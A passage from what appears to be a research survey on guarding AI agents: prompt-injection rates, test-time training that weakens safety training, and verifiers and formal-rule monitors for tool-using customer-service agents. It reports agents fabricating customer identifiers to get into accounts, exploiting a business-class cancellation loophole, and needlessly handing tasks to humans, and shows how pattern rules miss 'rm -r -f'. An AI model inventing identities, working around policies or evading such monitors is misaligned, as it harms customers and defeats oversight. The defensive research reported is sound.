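Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares prompt injection with and without extended thinking, its name for written reasoning before an answer. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with no safeguards outside the model:

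| Model | Coding, with / without thinking | Computer use, with / without thinking | Browser use, with / without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 / 17.44 | 7.14 / 6.21 | 31.5 / 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 2.25 / 6.04 | 0.93 / 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 3.70 / 4.30 |

For Opus 4.8, thinking more than halved the attack success rate in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. For Opus 5, it made little difference anywhere. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 had a much larger effect. With thinking on, the success rate in the browser fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. Because the models were tested without outside safeguards, this improvement must come from the model itself, but it is unclear from the figures which part of its development produced it. The test also compared only thinking with no thinking, so it doesn't show how robustness changes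 as reasoning gets longer.

### When weights change at test time

All these methods leave the weights fixed while the model answers. Test-time training updates the weights for each request, for example by training the model to predict the text of the prompt, and then discards the update. This can improve performance on difficult tasks, but it can also weaken the safety training that longer reasoning needs to work as a defence.

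Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, measured this with 50 harmful requests and ten answers to each. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the ten was harmful. Updating on the unaltered prompt alone raised the average success rate across models from 4% to 17%. The effect varied with model size and the number of updates. The rate for Llama 3 70B rose only from 4% to 8%, and the rate for Qwen3 32B never exceeded its original 2%.

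Attacks succeeded far more often when users could also supply the training examples, and the larger models were not safe from them. Antonelli and colleagues propose that providers check whether an update makes a private set of harmful texts easier for the model to predict, and flag the request if it does. The check detected their own basic attacks, but they do not expect it to withstand attackers who adapt to it.

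## Checking the plans and actions of tool-using agents

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are programs it can call to read or change something outside the conversation. An airline's agent might have one tool that looks up a booking and another that cancels it. Companies already have written policies for such work. An outside program can check each call against the policy before the tool runs, as a shield checks the actions of a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

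Two studies from 2026 tested such checks on customer-service tasks and got very different results. In the March study, a small language model checked the agents, which almost never completed a task without breaking a rule. In the November study, a program checked the agents' plans and tool calls against logical formulas. The agents broke none of the formulas, and the best one completed about 90% of its customer-service tasks.

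### A small language model as the verifier

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agent must follow a written policy, and it succeeds if the company's database ends up in the expected state.

In the simplest of the three designs compared, a model reads the policy and calls tools directly. In the second, Triad, a planner decides on the next step, an actor writes the tool call or reply, and a verifier approves it or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the actor tries again. The third, Triad-Safety, adds the policy's safety rules to the verifier's instructions. Each run used one small model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, for every role, so the verifier was no more capable than the actor it checked.

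A safe success is a completed task with no violation. In an unsafe success, the agent reaches the right final state but breaks a rule on the way, for example by changing an order without the customer's confirmation or using an invented customer number. The recovery rate is the share of episodes (simulated conversations) that succeed, safely or unsafely, after the system has blocked at least one action.

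The study covered 2,970 episodes. The table compares the simplest design with Triad-Safety:

| Model and domain | No verifier: all successes / safe successes | Triad-Safety: all successes / safe successes | Tokens used with Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 23.3% / 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 25.3% / 4.7% | 2.2 times |
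| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and domain, and 5.3% in the twelfth. Yet the verifier intercepted up to 94% of the rule-breaking calls that the actor proposed. Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers can identify violations but actors can't find a permitted alternative.

Their own data suggest another explanation. In retail, 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's episodes contained an identifier the model had made up or not obtained from the database. In one episode, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. That run had no verifier, but a verifier would probably have allowed the search, because its instructions require it to approve all searches for a customer's identity.

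The interception rate can't include most of these cases. At 94%, the verifier would reject about 16 bad calls for each one it let through. At least 620 of this model's 690 retail episodes with a verifier contained a made-up or unsupported identifier, which would imply about 10,000 rejections, but the whole study had about 2,500.

Recovery rates ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero in retail, where that model's lowest figure is based on three episodes. But episodes with no rejections or tool errors succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those with rejections but no tool errors. A rejection therefore made little difference to the chance of success, which was already low.

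After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the actor's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, one of which succeeded, so it hardly affected the results. It would matter more in a real system, where the rejected action might be a refund. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) instead describes keeping the call blocked and alerting a person when retries run out.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, notes that the evidence for the "verifier tax" comes from this one study and needs independent replication.

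### Rules written as formulas

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model's judgment with logical formulas. A language model first translates the company's policy into formulas, and people then check and correct them, which took a few hours for each benchmark. The formulas describe the record of tool calls, which lists each call's tool, inputs and result.

One airline rule says that the agent must confirm that no flight in a booking has already been flown before cancelling it. As a formula, this becomes

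∀ c: Cancel. ∃ c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

In words, every call *c* to the cancellation tool requires an earlier (≺) call *c′* to the No-Flown tool that concerned the same booking and returned "true".

Before acting, the agent writes its plan as a short program. Suppose a customer asks to cancel booking RES123, and the agent writes this plan:

1. Look up the booking.
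2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer made it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse.
4. Cancel the booking and finish.

SOTERIA passes the plan to Dafny, a program that proves properties of other programs. For every path through the plan, Dafny logs the calls that the path would make and tests the formulas at the end of the path. The path that ends in a refusal contains no cancellation, so it satisfies the rule. The other path cancels without first calling No-Flown, so it breaks the rule. SOTERIA rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool and reports the failed rule to the model. The model can then add the missing check after step 1 and resubmit the plan, with up to eight retries.

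Dafny also checks that each call's inputs are valid and that the plan can't get stuck. For example, a plan with one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for those more than 48 hours old would have no next step for a booking that is 30 hours old.

Some plans never pass every check, and an agent may depart from a plan that does. A monitor therefore tests every call during execution. It adds the proposed call to the record and blocks the call if any formula would become false. If an agent tries to cancel before calling No-Flown, the monitor sends it an instruction to call No-Flown first, along with the remaining steps of its plan. The monitor fails closed, because it blocks a forbidden call however many times the agent repeats it.

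Blocking alone can't enforce a rule that requires a later action. For example, one rule for file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Writing the file doesn't break the rule, so the monitor has no reason to block the call. The plan check can ensure that the reading step appears on every path.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested four models on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files, documents and a command line. They compared SOTERIA with an unguarded agent and three other guards. NeMo Guardrails asks a language model to judge each tool call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against explicit rules.

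With SOTERIA, 100% of runs conformed to the formulas for every model and benchmark. The highest rate for any other method was 93%. SOTERIA's success rate, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. The smallest gain was two tasks out of 43.

The perfect conformance is less surprising than it sounds, because the formulas that measured it were also the ones that the monitor enforced. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The success rates favour SOTERIA for the same reason, since they count a completed task as a failure if the agent broke one of the formulas. Comparing all completed tasks shows where SOTERIA also made agents more useful:

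| Model and benchmark | Best other method: completed | Best other method: completed without a violation | SOTERIA: completed, all without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 28.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
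| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The large gain in retail came mostly from giving the agent a plan. Without one, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. On Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA than without a guard. Many Toolathlon rules concern good practice, such as listing a folder before writing to it, so the extra violations in the unguarded runs did not necessarily cause harm.

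To measure what each part contributes, the researchers added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| Plan and verification | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| The same, with ready-made sub-plans | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verifying plans removed few violations, because nothing yet forced the agent to follow the plan. The sub-plans, which are verified procedures for common jobs such as refunds, raised the share of plans that passed verification from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. The monitor brought the largest gain. Gemini completed 62% of tasks both before and after the researchers added it, so blocking turned unsafe successes into safe ones. Blocking did not do this in *The Verifier Tax*.

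He and colleagues did not test the monitor without a plan, so the ablation can't show how much the plan helps an agent recover from a blocked call. AgentSpec is a rough comparison because it checks rules but offers no plan. Over five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA was limited to three planning retries and averaged a 50.8% success rate, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec. The difference is within the margin of error.

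The monitor adds almost no delay. Planning adds more overhead because the agent writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. On airline and retail tasks, SOTERIA cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole task, it cost 17% to 73% as much, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### What conformance leaves out

SOTERIA's formulas check only tool calls, so they can't enforce a rule about the conversation. For example, τ-bench's policies require the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before an irreversible change. *The Verifier Tax* counts a missing confirmation as a violation, but none of SOTERIA's formulas covers this requirement.

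A formula can also be weaker than the rule it came from. Three cases from the published list show how:

- The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer. The formula requires only an earlier search for a customer by email address or by name and postcode, so a search for an invented John Doe would satisfy it. Another formula limits the damage, because any order the agent opens must belong to an account it has looked up.
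- Airline compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount without checking which applies, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay.
- A customer who has not yet flown any part of a business-class booking can cancel it, however long ago they made it. In one unguarded run, the agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, which He and colleagues describe as a workaround that the policy does not permit. None of the formulas appears to forbid this.

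Translation from ordinary language is a general weakness of the approach. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. *NOMOS* (2026) adds that a program with no judgment will enforce a faulty rule exactly as written.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap by treating confirmation as data. The customer confirms on a separate trusted screen, and each confirmation can be used only once, for one exact change, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by claiming that the customer agreed. On τ²-bench, 338 of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD blocked were changes without a confirmation, so the omission from SOTERIA's formulas matters.

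LEANGUARD blocked every call that its rules forbid, but a language-model judge that read the whole policy still found violations in 5.6% of episodes, compared with 9.7% without a guard. Some of the remaining violations may be the judge's mistakes, and the rest would break rules that the researchers had not formalised.

### Recovering from a blocked call

An agent that learns only that its tool call failed may repeat it. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, observed this and built a guard that suggests an action as well as blocking calls. The guard represents the task as a game between the agent and its environment, and works out which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring the task closer to completion. For example, when it blocks a flight booking because the agent has not checked the distance, it recommends checking the distance.

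Explaining why an action was blocked helped only modestly in LEANGUARD's tests on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. When the system named the broken rule and gave a hint, the agents recovered 48 blocked actions, compared with 34 after a bare refusal. Even with explanations, they recovered under a tenth of all blocked actions. Task success was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations.

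LEANGUARD can also search for a permitted version of a blocked call without using the language model. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, LEANGUARD can suggest 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. In a replay of 252 calls that LEANGUARD had blocked because of their inputs, the search found a permitted alternative for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. The researchers have not yet used this search with a running agent.

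Whether an agent can recover from a blocked action seems to depend heavily on the task. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tested a guard on simulated price negotiations. In 42 of 50 episodes, the seller revised a blocked offer and then reached a valid agreement. A seller can often correct an offer by changing the price or the wording, whereas a customer-service agent may need information it doesn't have, or the policy may forbid the request altogether.

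### Limits during the search or after it

SOTERIA applies its rules first to a finished plan and then to each call. A planner can also apply rules while comparing possible actions, as C-MCTS does. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) compared applying constraints during planning with filtering afterwards, using the opening of the board game Risk.

A player describes a strategy in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into limits such as "place 5 troops on Territory A". A version of MCTS then keeps any action that breaks the current limit out of the search tree. The researchers measured how far the resulting troop placement was from the player's own, so lower scores are better.

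On 100 examples with GPT-4.1, applying the limits during the search took 9.8 seconds per example, while filtering afterwards took 13.6 seconds. The paper also reports that performance improved "from 0.86 to 0.75", presumably on the same distance measure. Its tables do not include this comparison, and they give the full method a much better distance of 0.51 with the same model. In a separate test of 200 examples, removing only the constraints raised the distance from 0.51 to 0.52, while removing both the constraints and the model's statements of intent raised it to 0.79.

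The evidence that early limits produce better plans is weak. The claim that they save time is more credible, because the search skips branches that a later filter would discard. Early limits also make mistakes in the rules more harmful, because a wrong limit can remove the best plan before the search considers it. About 18% of the territories in the extracted limits were wrong.

### Checking a plan while the model is writing it

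Reasoning models often draft several plans before giving a final answer, and they may discard a good one. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, check these drafts during generation. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the program pauses it and has a copy write out the plan implied by the reasoning so far. A verifier checks that plan against a formal description of the task, and SafeInferCom then does one of four things:

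- If the plan is valid, it stops the model and returns the plan.
- If the plan is safe but incomplete, it lets the model continue.
- If the plan breaks a rule, it adds the verifier's error message to the reasoning.
- If the same error appears at three checks in a row, it tells the model to rethink its whole strategy.

The copy sometimes misstates the reasoning. It agreed with human readings at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints. An inaccurate copy can cause unhelpful feedback, but it can't make the system return an invalid plan early, because the system returns the exact plan that the verifier checked.

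Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model on 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. "Checks afterwards" means that the verifier sends back errors in a finished plan, for up to three rounds. Each entry gives the success rate and the average number of tokens:

| Method | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10.4%, 2,720 | 54.8%, 2,808 | 82.8%, 1,955 |
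| Checks afterwards | 13.6%, 4,861 | 83.2%, 4,014 | 92.6%, 2,290 |
| Checks during writing | 14.2%, 3,953 | 78.2%, 3,220 | 93.2%, 2,337 |
| Both | 19.6%, 4,463 | 90.8%, 3,952 | 98.4%, 2,119 |

Checking during writing did not clearly beat checking afterwards, and on the 14-billion-parameter model it did worse but used fewer tokens. Combining the two gave every model its highest success rate and used fewer tokens than checking afterwards alone. The smallest model still failed on four problems in five, so precise feedback could not make up for a weak policy.

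Part of the gain came from stopping the reasoning before the model replaced a valid plan with a wrong one. On a set of lift-scheduling problems, the 32-billion-parameter model had already drafted a valid plan in 84% of the cases where its final answer was wrong. Models also revised unsafe drafts less than 37% of the time on average.

In these tests, an "unsafe" action was usually an impossible one, such as moving a block with another on top of it. A conventional planning program solved all 500 problems, so the method is more useful where no such program is available. VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks, has a program that checks plans but no ready-made planner. There, checks during writing raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20% to 59% and the tokens it used from 1,227 to 4,411. With both kinds of checks, it succeeded 69% of the time and used 7,823 tokens.

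### Where exact rules work

An airline's policy is easy to write as formulas because most of the facts it depends on are already data. A booking has a class, a date and a status, and a program can tell with certainty whether the agent checked if a flight had been flown before cancelling it. In the earlier formula for repeated sampling, a verifier that accepts no bad answers has *f* = 0, which raises the limit a/s to 1. A weak model then needs more attempts or fails to finish, but every tool call it makes obeys the policy formulas.

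The data has no direct equivalent of a broad idea such as "destructive", so SOTERIA's rule against destructive deletion looks for four pieces of text in a command, including `rm -rf`. It misses `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing but contains none of them. Another rule protects live systems by looking for "prod" in their names, so it would block deletions in a test system called "products-test" and allow them in a live one called "main". LEANGUARD avoids the first problem by blocking any tool whose effects it can't model, such as a general command line, but this also blocks harmless uses of those tools.

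*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested formal rules on recorded attacks against agents and concluded that their value depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), that study's generic rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. A company can avoid many such false alarms by writing rules for its own tools, but those rules can catch only harms that appear in the record. For example, an agent could email the whole company the business plan described earlier, which subtly recommends excluding certain clients, and still satisfy all of SOTERIA's rules for sending email. Those rules require a subject, some text and an address containing "@".
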